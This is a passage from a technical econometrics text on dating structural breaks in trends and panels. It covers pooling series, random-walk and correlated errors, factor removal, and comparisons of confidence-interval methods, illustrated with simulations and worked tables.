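2 × √(1/n1 + 1/n2) / √(the sum of bᵢ²/sᵢ²).

A series that bends twice as sharply as the others, relative to its noise, therefore counts as much as four of them. Kim (2010), in *Common Local Breaks in Time Trends for Large Panel Data*, derives a variance that reduces to the same expression if every series bends on the same date and the errors are independent with equal variance across series. If the variances differ, Kim's search is less precise, because it does not weight the series.

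Averaging the separately estimated dates loses almost no information about a bend, though it loses most of the information about a jump. If 25 equally informative series each date the bend with a standard error of two months, both the average and the joint search have a standard error of 0.4 months. If the series are not equally informative, a weighted average works, with weights proportional to bᵢ²/sᵢ². Series that do not bend must still be excluded from the average.

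An analyst can find several jumps one at a time in a single record, but Casini and Perron report a proof that this fails for bends in a linear trend. The analyst has to search for all the bend dates at once, and the number of combinations to fit rises quickly with the number of bends. Two bends in 100 dates require about 5,000 fits instead of about 100.

### Trends that jump and bend at once

In a joined trend the two lines must meet at the break, while a disjoint trend also allows the level to jump on the date the slope changes. Allowing for a jump when there is none loses most of the precision of the estimated break date. If the lines need not meet, a candidate date m periods late puts only m observations on the wrong line, which misses them by b, 2b and so on up to mb, where b is the change in slope. Only those observations help distinguish the candidate from the true date, so a longer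 record no longer improves the estimate.

In the monthly example, with 60 months on each side of the break, a date three months late fits better than the true one in about 17% of samples if the fitted model allows a jump, and in about 2% if it does not. Simulations by Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, show that when the trend bends without jumping but the fitted model allows a jump, the estimated dates cluster on either side of the true date instead of at it. Harvey and Leybourne say this matches Perron and Zhu's results.

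The opposite mistake, forcing the lines to meet when the level jumps at the break, biases the estimated date. If the level rises by δ and the slope by b, the estimate is about δ/b dates too early. For example, a jump of 0.1 with a slope increase of 0.05 a month moves it two months back. Pooling does not remove this error if the other series jump in the same direction as they bend, and the narrower interval then makes the wrong date look more certain.

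### Errors that accumulate

So far, an error at one date has had no lasting effect on the series. In many economic series, though, a good year leaves the level higher from then on. In a random walk, every shock has this kind of lasting effect.

If the errors follow a random walk, the analyst can take first differences. Each monthly change is then the slope of the trend plus an independent shock, so the bend becomes a jump of size b in the growth rate. The rules for jumps then apply, with a signal ratio of b²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. The 95% interval for the break date is ± 11σ²/b². Adding data before or after the break does not narrow this interval, but pooling N independent series divides its width by N.

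If the same monthly series, growing by 0.05 a month and then 0.10, has random-walk errors whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal ratio is 0.25 and the interval is ± 44 months. With 60 months of data on each side of the bend, the interval covers 88 of the 120 months, so it barely narrows down the date. With independent errors of the same standard deviation, the interval was ± 1.4 months.

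The series with independent errors looks rougher from month to month. Its monthly changes have an error standard deviation of 0.14, because each contains two errors, compared with 0.1 for the random walk. But a high reading in one month doesn't affect the next, so the trend becomes clear after several months. In a random walk, a few positive shocks in a row permanently raise the level and look like the start of a steeper trend.

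### How the date behaves in longer records

Perron and Zhu covered both kinds of error and both kinds of trend, and applied their results to real GDP per head in ten countries from 1870 to 1986. They and later researchers state convergence rates for the break fraction. The table converts these rates into the error in the date itself.

| Errors | Method | Joined trend | Disjoint trend |
|---|---|---|---|
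| Independent | Fit to levels | Error shrinks like 1/√T | Error does not shrink |
| Random walk | Fit to levels | Error grows like √T | Error grows like √T |
| Random walk | Fit to growth rates | Error does not shrink | Error does not shrink |

The first entry is the bend formula, in which n1 and n2 both grow with T. The entry beside it agrees with Kim's rates for panels and with the argument about lines that need not meet. The second row comes from Perron and Zhu's theorem for random-walk errors, as reported in *Fractional Unit Root Tests Allowing for a Structural Change in Trend* (2017). With these errors, the error in the estimated break fraction shrinks only like 1/√T, so the error in months grows as the record lengthens. This happens because a longer random walk wanders further from its trend, and some of that wandering is fitted as a bend when the trend is estimated from the levels.

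Working with growth rates stops the error from growing. Adding the previous value of the series to the levels regression as an explanatory variable also stops it, and restores the same rate for both kinds of trend.

Chang and Perron (2016), in *Inference on a Structural Break in Trend with Fractionally Integrated Errors*, extended the analysis to errors whose persistence lies between these two kinds. For joined trends, the estimate's rate of improvement falls steadily as persistence rises.

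### Telling the two kinds of error apart

The interval for the same bend can be ± 1.4 months or ± 44 months, depending on the kind of error in the series, so the analyst needs to know which kind it has. The way the data arise gives a first clue. Measurement mistakes tend to be independent, because each reading has its own. Shocks that change the quantity being measured, such as the loss of a factory, tend to persist. A series can contain both, and then its errors look independent over a few months and like a random walk over several years.

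A simple check on the data is to subtract the mean of the monthly changes separately before and after the suspected bend, and then compute the correlation between each change and the next. Independent errors make this correlation −0.5, because one high reading produces a rise followed by a fall. If the errors follow a random walk, it is zero. If each error is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new shock, it is −(1 − ρ)/2. An estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√n with n observations, which gives a rough idea of how much data the check needs.

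| ρ | Correlation between successive changes | Observations needed for a gap of two standard errors from a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 64 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 400 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 1,600 |

Forty monthly readings are enough to distinguish independent errors from a random walk, but not to distinguish a random walk from errors that fade by a fifth each month (ρ = 0.8). If several series have similar persistence and unrelated errors, pooling them estimates ρ more precisely, and ten series of 40 readings give roughly the same standard error as one series of 400. Pooling does not remove the small downward bias from subtracting estimated means, which for 40 readings is about as large as the gap between ρ = 0.9 and a random walk (ρ = 1).

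The formal tools are unit-root tests, whose null hypothesis is usually that the errors follow a random walk. Perron showed in 1989 that these tests are biased towards keeping the random walk when a series has independent errors and a bend that the test ignores. A test that allows for the bend needs a date for it, and the best way to estimate the date depends on the kind of error. If the errors do follow a random walk, the date from a levels fit is too imprecise for the test's standard critical values to apply. Kim and Perron proposed two solutions in 2009. One is to date the bend with the regression that includes the previous value. The other is to delete a window of observations around the estimated date, join the two remaining pieces and test the shortened series.

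### If the data cannot settle it

Choosing the wrong method causes problems in either direction. Suppose the errors follow a random walk but the analyst fits the levels and treats the residuals as independent. In the monthly example, with 60 months on each side, the residuals around the two fitted lines would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The bend formula would then give an interval of about ± 3 months, but the estimated date would typically be wrong by several times that much.

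If the errors are independent but the analyst uses growth rates, each error enters two successive changes with opposite signs, and a longer record no longer makes the search more accurate. A date six months late fits better than the true one in about 14% of samples of any length. If the fit also allows a jump, the estimate can be far worse. A jump in the level appears in the growth rates as a single spike, so with independent errors and a small break the search picks the largest spike in the noise. Harvey and Leybourne prove that the estimate is then unrelated to the true date in large samples.

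They propose a compromise that does not require the analyst to choose between levels and first differences in advance. The analyst subtracts a fraction r of the previous value from each observation, where r = 0 gives levels and r = 1 gives first differences. The analyst tries several values of r with every candidate date and keeps the combination with the smallest sum of squared residuals. If the search includes only r = 0 and r = 1, it wrongly picks first differences whenever ρ is above 0.5. Adding r = 0.9 limits this mistake to ρ above 0.95. In their simulations, the hybrid did well across a wide range of errors, while the two fixed methods did badly outside the conditions for which they were designed.

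The hybrid gives a better estimate of the date, but the width of the interval still depends on how persistent the errors are. An analyst with 40 readings and an estimated ρ of 0.8 cannot rule out a random walk, and if the errors do follow one, the bend formula gives too narrow an interval. The cautious choice is to report the interval from the growth rates unless there is good reason to believe the errors fade.

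Pooling makes the choice less important. The table shows the 95% interval for the monthly example with 60 months on each side of the break, when all the series bend by the same amount and their errors are unrelated.

| Number of series | Independent errors, in months | Random-walk errors, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 1.4 | ± 44 |
| 4 | ± 0.7 | ± 11 |
| 10 | ± 0.5 | ± 4.4 |
| 25 | ± 0.3 | ± 1.8 |

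When errors follow a random walk, one series is nearly useless for dating the bend, but pooling 25 of them gives a date accurate to within two months. The assumption that errors are unrelated across series also matters most in this case, because shocks that accumulate in one series often affect neighbouring series too.

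## When the errors of the series are correlated

All the pooled intervals so far assume that errors are unrelated across series, but one event often moves many series at once. A cold winter, for example, can cut output in several industries in the same month. If a shared shock raises every series just after some date, the panel looks as if it had a common jump there. Adding another series that received the same shock does not help distinguish the shock from a real jump.

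Correlated errors can also make the date easier to find. If one series jumps and a related series does not, the related series shows how much of the jump came from a shared shock rather than a break.

### One signal ratio for the whole panel

An analyst could combine several series by multiplying each by a weight and adding them up. The resulting index jumps by the weighted sum of the individual jumps. Its error variance depends on the variances of the separate errors and on the covariances between them. The highest signal ratio that any choice of weights can give the index is

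d′V⁻¹d.

The best weights for the series are V⁻¹d, where d lists the break size in each series and V⁻¹ is the inverse of the error covariance matrix V. The diagonal of V holds the error variances, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of errors. The weights are small for noisy series and for series that largely duplicate each other. They can be negative for a series that is useful mainly because its errors are correlated with those of the other series.

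When the errors are correlated across series, d′V⁻¹d replaces the sum of the signal ratios δᵢ²/σᵢ², where d is the vector of jumps δᵢ and V is the covariance matrix of the errors. The 95% interval for a common jump is then the estimated date plus or minus 11/(d′V⁻¹d). If the errors are uncorrelated, V contains only variances and d′V⁻¹d reduces to the sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ².

### Why the gain has a ceiling

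Suppose N series all jump by δ, their errors all have standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The series are interchangeable, so the best index is their plain average. The average jumps by δ, and its error variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Compared with one series, the signal ratio is therefore larger by a factor of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The table gives this factor, which is the number of independent series that the panel is worth.

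| Number of series | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The error variance of the average is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N. Adding series shrinks only the second term, so the gain can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, three series are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of series is equivalent to more than 2. If the errors of US consumption, investment and output had that correlation and the three growth rates fell by the same number of standard deviations, pooling them would shorten the confidence interval for the break date by a third, compared with two thirds if the errors were uncorrelated.

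A fairly low correlation is enough to undo most of the gain from pooling a large panel. For ten countries that each had the fall in GDP growth described earlier, the interval is ± 11 quarters when the errors are uncorrelated and ± 42 quarters when their correlation is 0.3. The same correlation between the monthly shocks of 25 random-walk series widens the interval for a common bend from ± 1.8 months to ± 14, but an analyst who ignored the correlation would still report ± 1.8.

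For a bend with errors that do not accumulate, d contains the changes in slope, and the interval narrows only with the square root of d′V⁻¹d. Pooling can therefore divide the interval's width by at most √(1/r), which is about 1.4 when the correlation r is 0.5.

A simple check for correlation is to divide each series' residuals by their standard deviation and average them across series at each date. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of this average over time is about 1/N. If it is four times that, then 1 + (N − 1)r is about 4, where r is the average correlation between series, and a confidence interval for the break date that assumes independence is about four times too short. The check works best when the jumps are similar in size and direction.

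### Series that do not break can sharpen the date

Suppose only one of two series jumps, and their errors have correlation r. The analyst can use the second series as a control, predicting part of the first series' error from it and subtracting that part. The remaining error has variance (1 − r²)σ², while the jump is as large as before, so the ratio of the squared jump to the error variance rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r²).

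The gain from a second series depends on what it does at the break. Measure each jump in standard deviations of its own series, and let the second series jump by a times as much as the first. The pair is then worth

(1 − 2ra + a²)/(1 − r²)

times the first series alone.

| Correlation | Control (a = 0) | Same jump (a = 1) | Opposite jump (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
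| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 20 |

Above a correlation of 0.5, a control is more useful than a second series with the same jump. A second series is least useful when a = r, which makes the expression exactly 1. A shared shock that moved the first series by one standard deviation would typically move the second by r standard deviations, so a jump in that proportion looks like an ordinary shared shock. At a correlation of 0.9, a control makes the interval about a fifth as long, but it adds nothing if it actually jumps by 0.9 times as much as the first series.

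Simulations by Eo and Morley can be used to check these formulas. They simulated two series of 300 dates with normal errors, a jump of one standard deviation in one or both series, and a correlation of −0.3, 0 or 0.3 between the errors of the two series. The table gives the full length of the 95% interval under their own method, which produces shorter intervals than the standard method.

| Series that jump | Correlation | Expected length in theory | Average length in simulations |
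|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| One | 0.3 | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| One | −0.3 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| Both, upwards | 0 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Both, upwards | 0.3 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Both, upwards | −0.3 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

The other five theoretical lengths equal 12.4 divided by the gains from the formula. When only one series jumps, the sign of the correlation makes no difference, because the analyst can use the other series to predict the error and subtract it in either case. When both jump upwards, a negative correlation helps because the errors then rarely push both series up together.

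The simulated intervals are about 30% longer than the theory predicts in every row, partly because an interval has to include whole dates. The ratios between the rows match the theory well. The experiment assumes that the analyst knows which series break.

Eo and Morley use US data to date the fall in the volatility of output growth in the early 1980s. Their interval for the break date is 18 quarters long when they use output alone and 8 quarters when they model output and consumption together, even though the fall mattered much more for output than for consumption. Some of the improvement comes from the joint model's assumption that the two series share a long-run growth rate.

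### Searching with a covariance matrix

Adding up the series' sums of squared residuals ignores the correlations between their errors. The analyst instead computes the covariance matrix of the residuals at each candidate date and picks the date at which its determinant is smallest. If the errors are normal, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the break date.

For two series, the determinant is proportional to the product of their sums of squared residuals minus the square of a third sum, which adds up the product of the two residuals at each date. The table applies this formula to the two ten-observation series used earlier to illustrate pooling.

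| Last observation before the break | Product of the two sums of squares | After subtracting the squared cross sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.4 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 85.4 |
| 6 | 70.0 | 45.0 |

Both criteria give observation 6 as the break date, but the one that allows for the correlation separates it much more clearly from the alternatives. Allowing for the correlation raises the total signal ratio from 9 to 21, because the residuals around the means at that date have a correlation of 0.6 while the means move in opposite directions. Ten observations are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the size of this improvement is only illustrative.

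The number of variances and covariances to estimate grows quickly with the number of series, from 15 for five series to 1,275 for 50. Once there are more series than dates, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and its determinant is zero at every candidate break date. Large panels therefore need a simpler model of the correlation.

### Common factors

A common factor is an unobserved shock that moves the errors of many series at once. The error of series i at date t is then

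hᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ,

where Fₜ is the factor, hᵢ is the loading, which measures how strongly the series responds to it, and eᵢₜ is an error that belongs to that series alone. A panel in which every pair of errors has correlation r has one factor and equal loadings. With one factor, 50 series need only 50 loadings and 50 error variances.

When the errors share a common factor, an ordinary pooled search can stop improving as series are added. With independent errors, the penalty for a wrong date grows faster than the noise as the number of series, N, increases. A shared shock moves the errors of every series in the same direction, so the combined noise grows in proportion to N, just as the penalty does.

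Kim (2011) showed that when the errors of series with a break in trend share strong common factors, the pooled estimate of the break date improves with more data only as fast as an estimate from a single series. Bai's result that the exact date can be estimated from a large enough panel also fails in this case, because it relies on errors that are independent across series.

The harm from a shared shock depends on how the break sizes relate to the loadings. If half the series jump up, half jump down by the same amount, and all have the same loading, the shock cancels in the comparison and the ordinary search works well. The shock does harm when series with larger loadings tend to have larger breaks in the same direction, or when all the breaks and loadings have the same sign.

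Most of the precision lost to correlation may still be recoverable. In the next table, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and each series that jumps does so by one standard deviation. Each entry gives the number of independent jumping series that would estimate the break date as precisely as the panel does.

| Number of series | All jump, best weights | Half jump, best weights | Half jump, ordinary search |
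|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 2.0 |

A panel of 100 series in which only 50 jump gives about 25 times as much information about the break date as one in which all 100 jump, provided the analyst uses the correlation. The analyst can estimate the common factor from the 50 series that don't jump and subtract it from the other 50, leaving them with smaller, uncorrelated errors. The ceiling of 1/r therefore applies only when the break sizes are proportional to the factor loadings. Otherwise, the information grows with the number of series.

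### Estimating the factor and subtracting it

Kim proposes removing the factor before searching for the date:

1. Take first differences of each series and subtract their average, which removes a straight trend.
2. Extract the main common movements in these changes by principal components, a method that finds the patterns over time that account for the most variance across the series.
3. Add up each pattern over time to recover the level of the factor.
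4. Estimate each series' loading and subtract its loading times the factor from the original series.
5. Run the ordinary pooled search on what remains.

The first four steps ignore the break, so the estimated factor could absorb part of it. Kim avoids this by assuming that the breaks are small and shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the panel grows. The factor estimate is then accurate enough to remove the correlation. If the breaks are large, some correlation remains, but subtracting the estimated factor does not move the break date, and large breaks are easy to date.

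Kim simulated panels in which every series jumps by one unit, the factor and the individual errors are both persistent, and the loadings lie between 0 and 2. The individual break dates vary slightly around a common mean, which is the date to estimate. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimate.

| Series | Dates | Factor left in | Factor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 26 | 17 |
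| 100 | 100 | 26 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 200 | 51 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 51 | 1.4 |

With the factor left in, the search did little better than picking a date at random, which would give typical errors of about 29 and 58 dates. Using 100 series instead of 20 made no difference. Removing the factor also removes about three quarters of the total squared break in this design, because the jumps are equal and the loadings are all positive, which makes the two nearly proportional. The remaining quarter was enough to find the date to within about a date and a half in the largest of these panels.

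The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimated break dates. Kim tested them on panels where every series breaks on the same date. With each series observed at 100 dates and the factor removed, the 95% interval contained the true break date in 42% of samples with 20 series and in 91% with 100 series. With the factor left in, coverage was about 30% in both cases. Coverage was higher for changes in slope. With 20 series, 100 observation dates and a slope change of 0.1, removing the factor raised coverage from 66% to 87%.

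Kim's results for jumps require the number of dates to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of series, whereas for bends it can grow in proportion to the number of series. Few monthly panels are long enough to make the condition for jumps plausible, although the simulations suggest the method can work well when it does not hold. The theory also assumes that the shared shocks fade, so it does not cover a factor that follows a random walk.

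### How many factors to remove

The analyst also has to choose the number of factors. Kim fitted a common bend to quarterly personal income in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1960 to early 2009.

| Factors removed | Estimated break | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1985 Q4 | 1984 Q1 to 1987 Q3 |
| 3 | 1983 Q4 | 1982 Q4 to 1984 Q4 |
| 5 | 1982 Q3 | 1981 Q2 to 1983 Q4 |
| 7 | 1974 Q4 | 1973 Q2 to 1976 Q2 |
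| 9 | 1974 Q3 | 1973 Q1 to 1976 Q1 |
| 11 | 1973 Q2 | 1973 Q1 to 1973 Q3 |
| 13 | 1975 Q3 | 1975 Q2 to 1975 Q4 |

Three standard criteria for choosing the number of factors selected 3, 11 and 13. Kim leans towards the larger numbers, which put the break near the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. But the estimates for 3 and 11 factors are more than ten years apart, and the intervals for 11 and 13 factors, each three quarters long, do not overlap. Each interval is conditional on the number of factors, so it leaves out what is probably the largest source of uncertainty. The estimates may differ because the extra factors absorbed a change in the 1980s that affected all the states in similar proportions.

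### Using explanatory variables to reveal the factor

Many panels include explanatory variables. In these panels a break is usually a change in a coefficient, such as the effect of interest rates on investment. If the shared shocks also move the explanatory variables, these variables can serve as controls for the shocks.

Baltagi, Feng and Kao (2015), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Panels with Structural Breaks*, use a method that Pesaran introduced in 2006 for panels without breaks. At each date they average the dependent variable and each explanatory variable across all series. The individual errors largely cancel, so the averages mainly reflect the common factors. They then regress every series on these averages and run a pooled search for the break date on the residuals.

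The averages can stand in for at most as many factors as there are averages, so a panel with one explanatory variable, which has two averages, can handle two factors. The loadings on a factor must not average to zero, or the factor would cancel out along with the individual errors. Every series must break on the same date, but the coefficients and the sizes of their changes may differ across series. Under these conditions, the probability of finding the exact break date approaches one as the number of series and the number of time periods both grow.

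In their simulations with 20 dates, adding series improved the estimate only after they removed the factor. With 200 dates, adding series helped even with the factor left in, though less than when it was removed. When they doubled the typical loading in the errors and left the factor in, adding series no longer helped even with 200 dates. Their theory shows that the estimated date converges to the true one but does not provide a confidence interval.

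Li, Qian and Su (2017), in *Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects and Multiple Structural Breaks*, allow for an unknown number of breaks. They let the coefficients change at every date but penalize each change, with a lighter penalty at dates where a preliminary fit shows a large change. Most estimated changes are then exactly zero, and the dates of the others are the estimated breaks. They estimate the factors by principal components along with the coefficients.

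"Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects and Multiple Structural Breaks" proves that its method finds the correct number of breaks and their exact dates with probability approaching one when the number of series and the number of periods are both large. The method requires all series to have the same coefficients, so it does not suit a panel in which some series react strongly to an event and others barely react. In data on 74 countries over 40 years, it found two breaks in the environmental Kuznets curve, the proposed relationship in which pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

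### Panels with few dates

Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021), in *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction*, also use averages across series, but only of the explanatory variables. Their estimate converges to the true date as the number of series grows, even if the number of dates stays fixed, so it suits panels with only a few dozen dates. If the number of dates grows too, the number of series has to grow faster. They also derive a confidence interval, and in their simulations their methods tended to perform well with as few as ten dates if there were enough series.

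The method requires at least as many explanatory variables as factors, and the variables must respond to the same factors as the series of interest. As with the penalty method, all the series have the same coefficients.

Their application covers stock returns in 61 countries over 38 weeks, from January to September 2020. They estimate a break in the first week of April. News about COVID-19 lowered returns before the break and had no effect afterwards. A common factor is hard to leave out of the model because world markets move together from week to week. The date fits their suggestion that central banks calmed investors by announcing large asset purchases in the second half of March, but other events in those weeks could have had the same effect.

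The table compares what the four methods need.

| Method | How it estimates the factor | Series (N) and dates (T) | Another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Principal components of the series | T grows at least like N² for jumps, or like N for bends | Small breaks |
| Baltagi and colleagues | Averages of all the variables | Both large | Same break date in every series |
| Li and colleagues | Principal components, along with the coefficients | Both large | Same coefficients in every series |
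| Karavias and colleagues | Averages of the explanatory variables | N large, T can be small | Same coefficients in every series |

Baltagi, Feng and Wang (2024), in *Nonstationary Heterogeneous Panels with Multiple Structural Changes*, show that averages of the explanatory variables still track shared factors that follow random walks. They also allow the loadings to change, possibly on different dates from the coefficients. In data on OECD countries, they find that the effect of foreign research spending on domestic productivity changed in 1992, which they attribute to faster globalisation. Their method needs many series with long records, and they note that it does not work if the series break on different dates.

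## Building the confidence interval

A pooled break date is useful only with an interval that contains the true date as often as its confidence level implies. Kim's intervals for jumps, for example, often missed the true date. Analysts can build the interval by putting a margin on each side of the estimated date, or by testing every possible date and keeping those that the test does not reject.

### A margin around the estimate

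Bai's 95% interval for a jump is the least-squares break date plus or minus 11 divided by the estimated signal ratio.

Qu and Perron extended this method in 2007 to several series, several breaks and changes in variance. If the variance changes at the break, the interval can extend much further on one side of the estimated date than on the other. Eo and Morley date the fall in the volatility of US output growth to the second quarter of 1983, and Qu and Perron's method gives a 95% interval from early 1969 to early 1984. The interval extends much further back than forward because the estimate is more likely to be late than early. A volatile period often contains a few calm quarters, so the search can easily assign some calm quarters after the break to the volatile period. It is less likely to assign volatile quarters to the calm period, where a very volatile quarter is rare.

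### The dates that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject

The alternative is to test, for each date, the hypothesis that the break happened then, and to keep the dates that are not rejected. If the test wrongly rejects the true date 5% of the time, the set of kept dates contains the true date in 95% of samples. A more powerful test rejects more of the wrong dates and gives a shorter set.

Eo and Morley use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with a break at the candidate date and with a break at the best date. For a jump in the mean of one series with T observations:

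1. Compute the sum of squared residuals for a break at each candidate date.
2. Divide each sum by the smallest one, take the natural logarithm and multiply by T.
3. Keep every date for which the result is at most 7.35. The cut-off is 5.94 for a 90% set and 10.59 for a 99% set.

The table applies these steps to the first ten-observation series used earlier.

| Last observation before the break | Sum of squared residuals | Likelihood ratio |
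|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 9.8 |

The 95% confidence set contains observations 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, but not observation 4, which has a high value. Bai's interval for the same data runs from observation 4 to observation 8.

The cut-off depends on how likely a wrong date is to fit much better than the true one. In large samples, the best-fitting date before the true break improves on the true date's fit by more than x with probability e^(−x/2), and the same holds independently for the best-fitting date after it. The ratio at the true date therefore stays below x with probability (1 − e^(−x/2))², which equals 0.95 when x is 7.35.

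The 95% likelihood-ratio set has an expected length of about 12.4 divided by the signal ratio, compared with 22 divided by the same ratio for Bai's interval. For a jump of half a standard deviation, that is 50 dates instead of 88. Bai's interval uses the estimated date and the size of the jump, but not how well other dates fit the sample. The likelihood-ratio set uses the fit at every date, so it can exclude a date close to the estimate if that date fits badly.

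If the errors are serially correlated, the cut-off has to be multiplied by the ratio of their long-run variance to their variance. At ρ = 0.5 this ratio is 3, and the cut-off rises to about 22. Alternatively, the analyst can add the previous value of the series to the regression, which removes the correlation and leaves the cut-off at 7.35.

For several series with independent errors, the analyst takes each candidate date, adds up T times the logarithm of each series' sum of squares, and compares the total with its smallest value across dates. The two toy series together give a 95% set of observations 4, 5 and 6. The set includes observation 4 again because the second series fits best there.

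### The Elliott and Müller set

Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, designed a set for breaks so small that a test might fail to detect them. They test each candidate date by looking for signs of a break anywhere else. For a jump in the mean, the steps are:

1. Fit separate means before and after the candidate date and compute the residuals.
2. Starting afresh on each side, add up the residuals one at a time to get a running total at every date.
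3. Square the running totals and add them up on each side. Divide each sum by the squared number of observations on that side and by the long-run variance of the errors.
4. Add the two results, and keep the date if the total is at most 0.745. The cut-off is 0.600 for a 90% set and 1.067 for a 99% set.

If the candidate date is right, each side has a constant mean and the running totals stay close to zero. If it is wrong, the jump falls inside one of the two sides, and that side's running total drifts away from zero until the jump. The fitted means remove any jump at the candidate date, so its size does not affect the test, and the interval's coverage stays accurate for small breaks.

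The set can have gaps, and it can be empty. If it is empty, every date leaves signs of another break, so the series probably has more than one. The toy series has only ten observations, which is too few for this test. Its statistic is 0.18 at observation 6 and below 0.6 at every other date, so the set excludes none of them.

The set also gets longer as the record grows, because the same few misplaced observations have less effect on the statistic in a longer record. A candidate m observations away from the true date raises the statistic by roughly m²δ²/(3nσ²), where n is the number of observations on the side that contains the jump. The distance at which the test can reject a date therefore grows with the square root of n.

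### How the three methods compare

Eo and Morley tested the three methods on artificial series of 100 dates with independent normal errors and a break in the middle. They allowed breaks only in the middle 70% of the record, a common restriction. Each cell shows the coverage of the 95% set and, after the slash, its average length in dates.

| Jump, in standard deviations | Likelihood ratio | Bai | Elliott and Müller |
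|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 / 18 | 0.90 / 23 | 0.94 / 30 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 / 58 | 0.87 / 94 | 0.95 / 77 |

The likelihood-ratio set is the shortest in both rows, and its coverage is slightly above 95%. With 300 dates and a jump of one standard deviation, its average length falls to 16 while the length of the Elliott and Müller set rises to 39. Bai's interval stays at 23, and its coverage improves to 94%.

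The margin method does worse for changes in variance. When the error variance fell from 1.5 to 0.5 in a series of 100 dates, Qu and Perron's interval was 58 dates long on average but contained the true date in only 73% of samples. The likelihood-ratio set was 34 dates long and contained it in 96%. With 300 dates, the coverage of Qu and Perron's interval rose only to 75%.

Elliott and Müller's simulations, which also use 100 dates with a break in the middle, show that Bai's interval can fail even when a test nearly always detects the break.

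| Jump, in standard deviations | Samples in which a 5% test detects the break | Bai: coverage / length | Elliott and Müller: coverage / length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 0.70 / 54 | 0.95 / 78 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 0.89 / 32 | 0.95 / 42 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 0.94 / 16 | 0.95 / 22 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 0.96 / 10 | 0.95 / 15 |

For a jump of 0.4, the coverage of Bai's interval is 0.70 here and 0.87 in Eo and Morley's experiment. Eo and Morley think the difference may come from which dates the search can choose. Elliott and Müller excluded only a few dates at each end. Near the ends, the mean on one side of the break is based on a handful of observations and can differ from the other mean by chance. Excluding 15% of the dates at each end avoids many of these false dates, but it also prevents the search from finding a recent break. In a record of 60 months, the search could not place a break in the last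 nine.

Persistent errors can make the Elliott and Müller set very long. In Eo and Morley's series of 300 dates, the set's average length rose from 28 to 69 when ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.6, while the lengths from the other two methods hardly changed. In *A comparison of alternative methods to construct confidence intervals*, Chang and Perron (2015) found that the set had by far the most accurate coverage of the methods they compared. But with persistent errors, or with the previous value in the regression, its length approached the whole sample as the break became larger. This is probably because a wrong candidate date leaves part of the jump in the residuals, where it raises the estimate of the long-run variance just as persistence would. A larger jump then raises the estimated variance along with the running totals, so the statistic never reaches the cut-off.

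The likelihood-ratio test can also reject the true date too often. *Confidence Sets for the Emergence, Collapse, and Recovery Dates of a Bubble* (2025) finds that tests of this type do so in finite samples for asset prices that grow explosively and then collapse. Good coverage in a series with a simple jump therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage in other models.

### Narrow intervals around breaks that never happened

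Eo and Morley also ran the three methods on series with no break. Since the data then give no reason to rule out any date, they counted how often each method kept every admissible date, meaning the middle 70% of the record. With 100 dates, the likelihood-ratio set did so in 92% of samples, Bai's interval in 57% and the Elliott and Müller set in 60%. Bai's intervals averaged 166 dates, which is longer than the record, but many were much shorter.

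A short interval can arise even when there is no break, because the search finds the largest gap between two means and the formula treats that gap as a real jump. In pure noise with 100 dates, the largest F statistic over the middle 70% of dates exceeds about 8.6 in one sample in twenty. If the largest F is 8.6 and occurs at observation 15, the estimated jump is 0.82 standard deviations, the signal ratio is 0.67 and the 95% interval is ±16 dates. An analyst who skipped the test for a break would report a 33-date interval for a break that does not exist.

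The likelihood-ratio set is partly protected against this. The ratio at any date is approximately the largest F statistic minus the F statistic at that date, so the set can exclude a date only if the largest F exceeds 7.35, and otherwise it contains every admissible date. In pure noise the largest F exceeds 7.35 in just under 10% of samples, which matches the 92% in the simulation.

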